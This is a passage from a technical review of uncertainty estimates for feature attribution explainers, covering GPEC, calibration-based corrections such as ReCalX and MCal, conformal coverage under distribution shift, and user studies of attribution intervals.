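A classifier's decision boundary is where its prediction switches from one class to another. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake and the same predicted diagnosis. If the boundary near them is jagged, cholesterol can be the top feature for one and sodium for the other. Each explanation may be free of sampling error, yet a doctor would be wrong to apply it to similar patients.

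Their method, GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation UnCertainty), adds uncertainty in such places. It treats an attribution as an unknown function of the case and asks how well the explanations of other cases would predict it. The answer depends on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. GPEC builds its kernel from the boundary:

1. Sample points on the decision boundary.
2. For each pair of points m and m′, estimate the length d of the shortest path between them that stays on the boundary.
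3. Set the similarity of the two points to exp(−λd), where λ is a setting.
4. For two cases x and x′, average these similarities over all pairs of points, giving most weight to points m near x and points m′ near x′.

On a straight boundary, the path between two points one unit apart has length 1, so with λ = 1 their similarity is 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the path has length 3, the similarity falls to 0.05, and the explanation at one point is less useful for estimating the explanation at the other.

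The uncertainty for a new case x is the variance from Gaussian process regression,

V = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where k(x, x) is the new case's similarity to itself, k lists its similarities to the cases already explained, K holds the similarities among those cases, and σ² is the explainer's sampling variance. Suppose there is only one explained case, and the kernel is scaled so that every case has a similarity of 1 to itself. A similarity of 0.9 and no sampling error give a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If a complicated boundary lowers the similarity to 0.5, the variance rises to 0.75. If instead the similarity stays at 0.9 but the explainer has a sampling variance of 0.1, the result is 0.26.

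Hill and colleagues first tried GPEC on an artificial boundary that oscillates rapidly in the middle and flattens towards the edges. Its average uncertainty was highest in the middle, whereas BayesLIME and BayesSHAP gave fairly uniform values. They then made real classifiers simpler, by penalising trees with many leaves or networks with large weights, and checked whether the uncertainty fell:

| Data | GPEC, least to most simplified | BayesLIME, least to most simplified |
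|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.097 → 0.095 |
| German Credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.085 → 0.045 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.236 → 0.078 | 2.452 → 0.737 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.029 → 0.028 | Not run |

GPEC responded as intended on the first three datasets but hardly at all on the photographs. BayesLIME's estimates fell by almost half on German Credit, although the paper describes them as relatively flat on tabular data. On the digits, BayesLIME's estimates fell by as large a proportion as GPEC's.

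In a case study, Hill and colleagues used survey data on 3,329 patients and a model that predicts diabetes. Five patients had sodium levels below the normal range, but BayesLIME gave sodium almost no importance for them. GPEC assigned these attributions medium uncertainty, which the researchers take as a reason to investigate further. GPEC also flagged the attributions for patients with two to four overnight hospital stays, perhaps because the model had overfitted to a small group. The researchers did not establish whether any of the flagged attributions was misleading.

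GPEC's intervals are also hard to interpret. The variance formula doesn't contain the attributions, and only the sampling variance σ² differs between features. The boundary part is therefore the same for every feature, including one that the model never uses. It also isn't in the same units as the attributions unless the analyst rescales it. The paper reports no coverage test, and it is unclear what the intervals should cover, since anyone who wants the explainer's output for a new case can run the explainer. GPEC's intervals are better understood as a warning that explanations may change quickly for nearby inputs.

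The method works only for classifiers, and it depends on how well the sampled points represent the boundary. Preparation took 22 to 36 minutes on the tabular datasets, almost all of it for sampling the boundary, and more than four hours on the photographs. After that, estimating the uncertainty for 100 images of digits took 13 seconds, compared with almost 12 hours for BayesSHAP.

### Unreliable probabilities on perturbed inputs

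GPEC and BayesLIME both assume that the model's outputs are correct. But explainers query the model on unusual inputs, such as photographs with most of the pixels blacked out. The outputs for these inputs can be consistently wrong in one direction, and more queries of the same kind don't remove that error.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, study this problem by checking whether the model's predicted probabilities are calibrated, that is, whether they match actual frequencies. They measure calibration error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual class frequencies and the predicted probabilities. If a model says 90% where the actual frequency is 60%, the error is

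0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

They link this error to explanations through the predictive power of a set of features S. This is how much the average loss falls when the model sees the features in S intact instead of having every feature perturbed. The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the model gave to the true class. With S intact, the average loss is

H(Y) − I(S) + CE(S)

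where H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, I(S) is the information that the model's output carries about the outcome, and CE(S) is the calibration error. If perturbing every feature means replacing them all with fixed values, the model's output is then constant, and the loss is H(Y) + B, where B is the divergence between the actual class frequencies and that constant output. Subtracting gives

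predictive power of S = B + I(S) − CE(S)

Calibration error can therefore reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose the model's output carries 0.20 units of information when only income is intact and 0.15 when only savings are. If the calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.01 respectively, predictive power is B + 0.10 for income and B + 0.14 for savings, so savings rank higher even though income is more informative. With perfect calibration under every perturbation, B and CE(S) are both zero, and predictive power equals the information.

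For a single explanation, Decker and colleagues prove a much weaker result. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 · CEmax + √(8 ln(1/δ))

where CEmax is the largest calibration error over all subsets. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore true but uninformative at that confidence level, and the case for better individual explanations depends on experiments.

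### Recalibrating the model for the explainer

ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, adapts temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 98%, and with T = 2 this falls to 88%. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one T for every input and fits it on unperturbed cases. ReCalX fits a separate one for each level of perturbation:

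1. Divide the share of perturbed features into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. For each bin, perturb 200 labelled cases in ten random ways each.
3. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these 2,000 inputs.
4. Whenever the explainer queries the model, apply the temperature for that level of perturbation.

The levels need separate temperatures because the errors vary with them. For most models, calibration got worse as the explainer perturbed more features, but for ResNet50, an image network, it was worst when few pixels were masked. These are the errors at the worst level for each model:

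| Model and data | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs with black patches | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, same photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple network, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Residual network, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

ReCalX reduced the worst error by 80–97% for the image models and by 7–92% for the tabular ones, while ordinary scaling sometimes increased it. These figures measure the error at the worst perturbation level, but the theorem for single explanations uses the error for the worst individual subset. ReCalX applies the same temperature whether the masked area is a tumour or an equally large patch of background, so large errors for particular subsets could remain.

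The explanations improved on several measures. On an electricity-price dataset, Decker and colleagues removed the three highest-ranked features and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one, so the features ReCalX ranked highest were more useful. For Kernel SHAP on DenseNet121, another image network, the largest change in the explanation after a tiny change to the photograph fell from 2.65 to 1.54. With blurring instead of black patches, it fell only from 2.78 to 2.40.

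An earlier paper on the method, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compares saliency maps with the regions that people consider important. The rank correlation for a DenseNet's Shapley values rose from 0.164 to 0.240, but the share of positive attribution inside the box around the labelled object rose only from 36.2% to 38.2%. Agreement with people is weak evidence in any case, because a network can rely on things that people ignore, such as the watermark on the horse photographs.

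ReCalX also changes what the attributions explain, from the model's original probabilities to the recalibrated ones. This suits a scientist looking for informative features. But an auditor of a lender that rejects applicants above a 20% risk of default may need to explain the original probabilities, even if they are poorly calibrated, because the lender used them to make its decisions.

Temperature scaling can't change which class has the highest probability, so it can't correct a network that ranks the wrong class first. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumour". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The network made this kind of error consistently in one direction. If it gives a masked scan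 an 80% probability of being healthy, a higher temperature can bring that closer to 50% but never below it.

The method MCal replaces the model's raw scores z with Wz + b. It chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones as closely as possible, so it can change a masked scan's prediction from "healthy" back to "tumour". On brain scans, LIME and SHAP were better at finding regions sufficient to preserve the original prediction when applied to the corrected model. But MCal uses only the scores, so if a scan with a hidden tumour and one with a visible tumour produce the same scores, it must correct both in the same way.

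## Coverage when the data change

Most of the coverage tests so far used new cases from the same source as the data used to build the intervals. But a lender may set up its explainer with one year's applicants and use it on the next year's, whose incomes, jobs and debts may differ. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the features change but their relationship with the outcome doesn't. If the relationship changes, for instance because a recession makes the same kind of applicant default more often, they call it concept shift.

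| Interval | What it depends on | What a shift does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of SHAP for a fixed model | A fixed background distribution | The interval stays valid for the old background, but may answer an outdated question |
| Bayesian interval over possible models | A posterior fitted to relevant data | The posterior can stay centred on an old relationship |
| Conformal interval | Exchangeable calibration cases and new cases | The guarantee no longer holds |

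### An outdated background

SHAP explains how a case differs from the background data, so changing the background changes the quantity being estimated. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is b(x − m), where b is its weight, x its value and m its average in the background. Suppose income has a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the explainer estimates m from 400 past applicants. The attribution then has a standard error of 2 × 1/√400 = 0.1.

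If the average income of applicants rises by 0.3, Alice's attribution relative to current applicants falls by 0.6, which is six standard errors. The old 95% interval would contain this new value in only about one in 37,000 samples. It would still contain her attribution relative to past applicants in 95% of samples.

Much smaller shifts also reduce coverage of the new target. A rise of 0.05 in average income would lower it to 83%, and a rise of 0.1 would lower it to 48%. As with other systematic errors, having more of the old data makes the problem worse. With 40,000 past applicants, a rise of only 0.01 would lower coverage to 48%.

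Nonlinear models behave similarly because a SHAP value is an average over background cases, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves. Suppose the attribution for Alice's savings averages −0.12 against past applicants, with an interval from −0.15 to −0.09, and −0.02 against new applicants who do gig work. If gig workers make up 20% of the current background, her attribution is −0.10, which is still inside the interval, but if they make up half, it is −0.07, which is outside.

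The right background depends on which applicants the lender wants to use for comparison. The lender should keep the old background to explain last year's rejection relative to last year's applicants. To compare Alice with today's applicants, it needs a new sample, which is easy to get because SHAP requires only their features, not their outcomes. *RelShap* (2026) reports that using the full dataset instead of the training data as background makes a negligible difference as long as their distributions match.

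Some explainers, such as LIME on photographs and integrated gradients with a black baseline, use no background data, so for a fixed model, a shift in the population doesn't change the values they estimate.

### Posteriors fitted to old data

BayesLIME computes its posterior from queries to the model, so a change in the population doesn't affect it. A posterior over models is more vulnerable to such a change because it comes from past cases and their outcomes.

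Covariate shift does little harm to a posterior over models if the class of models contains the true relationship. That relationship stays the same, and the posterior is usually wider where past cases were scarce. If the class is too simple, though, the best model in it can change when the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose the outcome is x² and the analyst fits a straight line. The best slope is 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 3 when x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. More data from the first range would only make the analyst more certain of a slope of 1.

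Concept shift changes the effect that an interval should contain, even if the model class was right. If the effect of income falls from 2 to 1.5 and the posterior from old data has a standard deviation of 0.1, a 95% interval calibrated for the old effect will contain the new one about 0.1% of the time. A wrong prior can also lower coverage, but more data usually corrects it. After concept shift, more old data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

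### How much coverage a conformal interval can lose

The loss of conformal coverage has a simple upper limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. One such event is that an interval contains its target. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the old distribution and d is its distance from the new one, then

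coverage on new cases ≥ stated coverage − d

Suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes. The distance between the old and new distributions is 0.20, so 90% intervals keep at least 70% coverage. Coverage drops to 70% only if, before the change, the intervals missed every self-employed applicant and nobody else. If they covered 92% of employees and 72% of the self-employed, coverage falls from 90% to 86%.

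With many features, the limit can be too loose to help. If one normally distributed feature shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the distance is 0.12. If 16 independent features each shift by that much, the distance is 0.45, and the guaranteed coverage of a 95% interval falls to 50%. The actual loss of coverage could be far smaller, because coverage depends only on how the errors change. The distance between the old and new distributions of errors gives a tighter limit, but measuring it requires the true answers for new cases.

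In 2023, Barber and colleagues proved a more general bound on the loss of coverage, using a weighted total variation distance. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the bound applies even when nobody can specify the shift exactly. If the data drift gradually, a lender can reduce the possible loss of coverage by giving recent calibration cases more weight, although the calibration then relies on fewer cases.

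Coverage losses can be large in practice. *KMM-CP* (2026) tested ordinary conformal prediction on predictions of molecular properties and averaged the gap between stated and actual coverage over levels from 50% to 90%. When test molecules were a random sample, the gap was 1.2 percentage points on the AMES dataset, 0.4 on HIV and 3.5 on BBB-Martins. When the test molecules differed in structure from the calibration molecules, the gap rose to 8.4, 18.3 and 45.8 points, respectively.

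A shift can also raise coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* describes a simulation in which the outcomes were noisier for larger x and the new cases had mostly small x. The 90% intervals covered 94.6% of the new cases because the intervals were about 18% wider than necessary.

These figures are all for predictions. Some attribution intervals can be recalibrated sooner than prediction intervals, because their targets don't depend on outcomes. A lender that uses a fast explainer with conformal intervals can run the slow explainer on a few hundred recent applicants and recalibrate immediately. Chandy and colleagues' method needs recorded outcomes, so a lender using it would have to wait until new borrowers repaid or defaulted.

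### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore coverage by giving more weight to calibration cases that are common among new cases. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = probability of x among new cases / probability of x among old cases

When the self-employed share rises from 10% to 30%, each self-employed calibration case gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each employee gets 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. For a 90% interval, the method then works as follows:

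1. Attach each calibration case's weight to its error.
2. Add an infinitely large error with the weight of the new case.
3. Sort the errors and add up the weights, starting from the smallest error.
4. Use the first error at which the running total reaches 90% of the whole.

This procedure guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the density ratio is known and only the features have shifted. But if the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, step 4 returns the infinite error and the interval is infinitely wide. For example, if two of 200 calibration applicants were self-employed and the self-employed share rises from 1% to 30%, a new self-employed applicant has 13% of the weight, so her 90% interval is infinitely wide. If the old data had no self-employed applicants, no weighting could correct for their absence.

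Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, each with five features. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known probabilities.

| Test data and method | Average coverage of 90% intervals |
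|---|---|
| No shift, unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shift, unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The weights were estimated by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that doesn't matter. This requires a sample of new cases but not their outcomes. Logistic regression and random forests both gave 91.0% coverage, though the random forest's intervals were sometimes much longer.

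The test was easy because it had only five features and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Two statistics papers on related problems suggest what can go wrong. In *Efficient Transported Distributional and Quantile Treatment Effects with Surrogate-Assisted Missing Primary Outcomes* (2026), estimated density ratios became less accurate as the two populations became more different. In *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026), 95% confidence intervals had close to 95% coverage only when the model of the shift was right.

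Weighting also makes coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 1,000 calibration cases, the effective sample size after reweighting is about 690 when the self-employed share rises from 10% to 30%, and about 105 when it rises from 1% to 30%.

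The rule ignores which cases the intervals miss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a more exact result for large calibration sets. With m calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the variance of coverage between calibration sets is approximately

[α² · E(w) + (1 − 2α) · E(w · miss)] / m

where both averages are over new cases, and "miss" is 1 if the ideal interval misses the case and 0 otherwise. In the milder example, with 90% intervals, the standard deviation of coverage is 1.6 percentage points if all the misses are self-employed applicants and 0.9 if they are all employees. In the first case the 1,000 calibration cases are worth only about 350, half of what the rule of thumb suggests.

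Weighted conformal prediction suits intervals around a fast explainer. If the model and background are fixed and the slow explainer is exact, an applicant's features completely determine the target, so only the distribution of features can shift. If the lender retrains the model or updates the background, the same features can give a different target, and the lender needs new calibration cases.

The theorem by Chandy and colleagues comes closest to a coverage guarantee for attributions under shift. Their bound for weighted averages over patients also holds for a new population with those weights, provided outcomes depend on the features in the same way as before. Users can build the intervals without knowing the density ratio, but the guarantee has a slack term that depends on this ratio and can be large. They didn't test the guarantee on a shifted population.

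### Experiments on uncertain and shifted cases

No published study seems to have measured how often attribution intervals contain their targets after the data change. Existing experiments mainly measure whether explanations are stable (similar across models or small changes to the input) and faithful (consistent with how the model responds when features are hidden). For conformal intervals around a fast explainer, it would be straightforward to test coverage directly by calibrating the intervals on one year's applicants, running the slow explainer on the next year's, and counting how often its attributions fall outside the intervals.

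Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, compared explanations for "out-of-distribution" cases with those for other cases. Despite the name, these cases didn't come from a new population. They were test cases on which an ensemble of similar models disagreed unusually strongly. The experiments covered three tabular datasets, two types of model and five explainers. These are the variances of attributions across the ensemble for census-income data, in thousandths:

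| Explainer | Other cases | Cases with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.0 | 46.5 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 20.4 | 20.0 |

The higher variance of the Shapley values follows partly from their definition. They have to add up to the prediction minus its average, so models that disagree about the prediction generally disagree about the attributions too. The faithfulness scores were close to zero in both groups (0.00 and −0.01 for exact Shapley values), which gives little reason to think faithfulness was worse for the uncertain cases. The study measured stability, faithfulness and some other properties of the explanations, but not interval coverage.

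Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) used new populations in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*. Their method explains a photograph by selecting its most important regions one at a time. To estimate uncertainty, it adds random noise to the network's weights and measures how sensitive the output becomes. It then gives priority to regions with low uncertainty. Their main test used CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and three shifted alternatives. An insertion score is the average probability of the class as regions are revealed in order of importance, and a deletion score is the average as they are hidden, so better explanations have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores.

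| Photographs | Insertion, earlier method | Insertion, new method | Deletion, earlier method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Other North American birds | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Non-animal objects | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Distorted CUB photographs | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Under shift, insertion scores fell but deletion scores improved on the same photographs. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the insertion scores that explanations get much worse, but both changes would occur if the network gave lower probabilities to unfamiliar images, even if the explanations were as good as before. Comparing the two methods on the same photographs is fairer, and there the new one has a modest advantage. In a second test, on object detection, the new method raised insertion scores but usually made deletion scores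 worse. Insertion and deletion scores measure faithfulness. The method's coverage can't be tested because it uses uncertainty to choose regions and produces no intervals.

*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (2020) estimates a feature's importance from the change in predicted loss when the feature is masked, and trains the loss estimator to withstand distribution shifts. Its tests measured faithfulness and robustness.

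In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) ask whether a model's uncertainty about a prediction can be used to identify unreliable explanations before computing them. For a random forest, the variance between trees takes almost no computation. For a neural network, 50 passes with dropout take about 1% of the computation needed for a LIME explanation with 5,000 perturbations. A lender could skip explanations for the most uncertain cases or use a more thorough explainer on them.

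In one test, they added noise of varying strength to 500 cases from each of three datasets and counted a SHAP explanation as stable if its ranking of features stayed similar (a rank correlation of at least 0.7). They then skipped the most uncertain half of the cases. The first column below follows from their published precision and recall:

| Dataset | Stable, all cases | Stable, after skipping half | Stable explanations lost |
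|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 43% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

Uncertainty was therefore a useful signal for beans and rice but a weak one for wine. With a neural network and LIME, skipping uncertain wines slightly reduced average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725.

The link between uncertainty and stability was weakest when some features were shuffled between cases. Shuffling keeps each feature's own distribution but breaks the relationships between features, and real shifts can do the same. For example, a lender's new applicants could have ordinary incomes and ordinary debts in unusual combinations.

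Mikriukov and colleagues also report that explanations were more faithful when the model was confident, since replacing the top SHAP features with typical values changed confident predictions more. However, confident predictions tend to be further from the average, so they may change more however faithful the explanation is. The study measured stability and faithfulness, not coverage.

### Changes in attributions as an alarm

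Lenders and insurers often need to detect a shift before they know any outcomes. Shaikhina and colleagues describe an insurance team that suspected its model was missing risky new customers but couldn't check because the true labels wouldn't be available for several months.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes monitoring a model's feature attributions for changes. The method computes attributions for the training cases and the new cases, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does better than guessing on held-out cases, the distribution of attributions has changed, which Mougan Navarro calls explanation shift.

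In the linear example, the average attribution for income among past applicants is zero. If average income rises by 0.3 and the explainer keeps the old background, the average attribution for new applicants rises to 0.6. With 100 new applicants, the standard error of this average is about 0.2, so the change is easy to detect. If the lender updates the background with every batch of applicants, the average stays at zero and no longer reveals the change. A lender therefore has reason to keep the old background for monitoring even if it uses a new one to explain decisions.

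Attributions can be a better signal of changes in a model's behaviour than either the inputs or the predictions alone. If a model ignores a feature, a shift in that feature doesn't change marginal SHAP values, so it causes no false alarm. If a model adds income and savings, and average income rises by 1 while average savings fall by 1, the distribution of predictions may not change, but the attributions for both features will. In the thesis's experiments, monitoring explanation shift was more sensitive to changes in model behaviour than methods based on data shift.

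An alarm that monitors attributions can't detect pure concept shift. If the same kinds of people apply for loans but more of them default, the model's inputs and outputs don't change, so its attributions don't change either.

In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) report that Amazon's and Google's commercial monitoring tools already track attributions. They object that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably means that performance has fallen, and that attributions may be unreliable on shifted data. Their alternative matches each new case with a similar old one, estimates how much the model's loss has changed, and uses Shapley values to divide the change among the features that shifted. It doesn't require outcomes for the new cases, but no method can estimate performance under every possible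 shift without further assumptions.

Another approach uses the model's uncertainty to look for the source of a shift in the data. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) compute how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction, and use conformal intervals to test whether a feature's contributions are concentrated around zero. The coverage guarantee for these intervals assumes exchangeable cases, so it doesn't extend to the shifted cases that the method is partly intended to find.

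Attributions may also help identify when conformal prediction is likely to fail. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of data from the COVID-19 pandemic, found a correlation of 0.853 between how concentrated a model's SHAP values were on one feature and how badly coverage failed. A model that relies mostly on one feature gets little information from the others when that feature moves outside its usual range.

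## Experiments on people who are shown the uncertainty

An interval around an attribution can have perfect coverage and still make no difference to the decisions of the person who reads it. To find out whether it does, researchers need to show the interval to some people and not to others. Many experiments come close to this but vary something else. Suppose that a loan officer is reviewing a model's advice to reject Alice:

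| What the experiment varies | What only one group of officers sees |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the prediction | Alice's 40% risk of default could be anywhere from 34% to 46% |
| Uncertainty of the attribution | The 12 points that her savings add to the risk could be anywhere from 9 to 15 |
| Presence of an explanation | Her savings add 12 points to the risk |

A direct test of attribution intervals has to vary the uncertainty of the attributions while showing both groups the same prediction and attributions. Only one controlled experiment seems to have done this, and its participants were members of the public.

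### A wine-inspection task

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, asked people to act as quality inspectors at a winery. For each wine, participants saw five chemical measurements and a model's estimate of the wine's quality on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave their own estimate, then accepted the wine if they thought it scored above 50 and rejected it otherwise.

The uncertainty came from noisy measurements of alcohol and vinegar taint, so each interval was meant to contain the attribution for the correctly measured wine. People might react differently to intervals that show sampling error.

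There were five versions of the system:

- no attributions;
- plain attributions, as a bar chart with numbers;
- the same attributions, each with a ± figure for a 90% interval;
- attributions that shrink when the measurement behind them is uncertain;
- shrunk attributions with their own ± figures.

Every version also displayed the uncertainty of the measurements and of the final score, so the plain version and the one with intervals differed only in the ± figures. This isolates the effect of those figures unusually well. It may also have made an effect harder to find, because participants without the intervals could already see which measurements were noisy and how uncertain the final score was.

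The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 270 people who attempted the survey, 147 passed a screening quiz and finished, and the analysis included 131. Each person judged 15 wines with each of two of the versions, so roughly 50 people used each version. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and worked under time pressure.

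| Version | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions out of 15 | Trust, from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attributions | 15.3 | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| With intervals | 18.3 | 12.0 | No significant difference from plain |
| Shrunk | No significant difference from plain | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Shrunk, with intervals | No significant difference from plain | 13.6 | 1.87 |

The intervals added 3.0 seconds (about 20%) to each decision and did not significantly improve correctness, trust or confidence. Participants made slightly fewer correct decisions with the intervals, but that difference wasn't significant either. Wang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.001 because they made many comparisons. With about 50 people per version, they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

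### Shrinking the uncertain attributions

To shrink the attributions, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the sum that LIME minimises:

λ · Σ σᵢ² wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i in the linear approximation, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its measurement error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A precisely measured feature has a σᵢ of zero and escapes the penalty, so it can take over some of the credit. In one example, the attribution for alcohol fell from 2.5 to 1.3 and that for vinegar taint went from −1.2 to −0.5, while the attribution for sulphur dioxide rose from 0.9 to 1.4.

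Participants who saw shrunk attributions without intervals made 1.29 more correct decisions out of 15 than those who saw plain ones. This increase is significant according to the paper's text but not according to its summary table. The increase in trust is significant in both.

Wang and colleagues conclude that shrinking improves decision quality, measured as the distance between a participant's estimate and the wine's real score, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Neither shrunk version was significantly better than plain attributions. The improvement was significant only when they compared shrinking with the version that showed full-sized intervals, or with that version and the plain one pooled together.

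A larger problem is that the researchers chose only wines for which the model's score and the real score were on the same side of 50, so the system was always right. They warned participants that it could be wrong, but anyone who followed its original score would have made all 15 decisions correctly. Participants who made more correct decisions may therefore have judged better or just followed the system more often.

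Participants decided correctly on 84% of wines with plain attributions and on 93% with shrunk ones. If they had followed the system just as often when it was wrong, they would have caught 16% of its errors with plain attributions and 7% with shrunk ones. Wang and colleagues expect that shrunk attributions would lead people to trust wrong predictions, but they did not test this because people need many trials with feedback, or expert knowledge, to learn when to distrust a system.

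Shrinking also changes the explanation but not the model, which still depends on alcohol as much as before. A user who sees a small attribution for alcohol could therefore wrongly conclude that a bad reading would hardly matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend displaying both explanations together. They also describe a way to retrain the model to depend less on uncertain measurements, but they didn't use it with participants because different predictions would have confounded the comparison.

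### How people used the intervals

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from a university while they tried the system. Most understood that a noisy measurement makes its attribution uncertain. Many felt the intervals helped them understand the system, but participants used them in very different ways.

One participant used an interval to justify what she already believed. She thought a low level of vinegar taint should raise a wine's score, but the system gave it an attribution of −0.1, with an interval of ±1.0. She reasoned that the attribution could be positive and added a point to her estimate of the wine's score. She put the attribution at 1.1, which was above the interval's upper limit of 0.9.

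Others picked whichever end of the interval suited their attitude to risk. One participant looked at the worst case for alcohol and became more confident about rejecting the wine. Another added the uncertainty to the score and leaned towards accepting a borderline wine because it "has a chance to be above 50".

A third participant counted the same uncertainty twice. He had already seen that the final score was uncertain by ±1.9. The intervals only showed how much of that uncertainty came from each measurement, but he took them as additional uncertainty and widened his own estimate. The arithmetic can also confuse people, because the squares of independent uncertainties add, not the uncertainties themselves. Intervals of ±1.5 and ±1.2 combine to about ±1.9, not ±2.7.

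Attitudes to uncertainty may also explain why the average effect was so small. In an exploratory analysis of the main experiment, participants who were comfortable with uncertainty gave estimates an average of 2.1 points from the system's score when they saw the intervals, compared with 3.6 points for those who were less comfortable with it. If intervals move some people's estimates closer to the system's score and other people's further away, the effects can cancel out in the average.

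Experts can misread the intervals as well. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that plots how features interact and how uncertain the explanation is. Everyone who tried it was highly experienced in machine learning and eventually understood the display, but one person first mistook the explanation's uncertainty for that of the model's prediction. A lender that showed both kinds of interval on one screen would have to label them carefully.

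The way a chart displays an interval can bias readers. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) discusses the "within-the-bar bias", the tendency to judge values inside a bar more probable than values equally far beyond its end. If a bar for Alice's savings ends at 12 points and the interval runs from 9 to 15, a reader with this bias would consider 10 more likely than 14. Drawing the attribution as a dot with a line through it would remove the bar, but nobody seems to have tested this design for attributions.

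More detailed charts don't necessarily help people understand explanations better. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people on explanations of house prices that didn't show uncertainty. Plain bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which line up the bars to show how they add up to the prediction, even though the questions tested whether people understood that the attributions add up.

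People read too much into plain attributions, and intervals might still correct that. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 participants four kinds of explanation of a simple model and asked them which statements each one supported. Feature importance was one of the easiest kinds to understand, but participants were especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from it. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. The experiment included no intervals, so it didn't test whether they would have made people more careful.

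### Better explanations without visible intervals

Slack and colleagues ran a small user study of BayesLIME that tested the quality of its explanations, not the intervals it computes. The participants, 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science, tried to recognise handwritten digits with the parts that the explanation marked as most important hidden. A good explanation finds the parts that make a digit recognisable, so hiding them should cause more errors.

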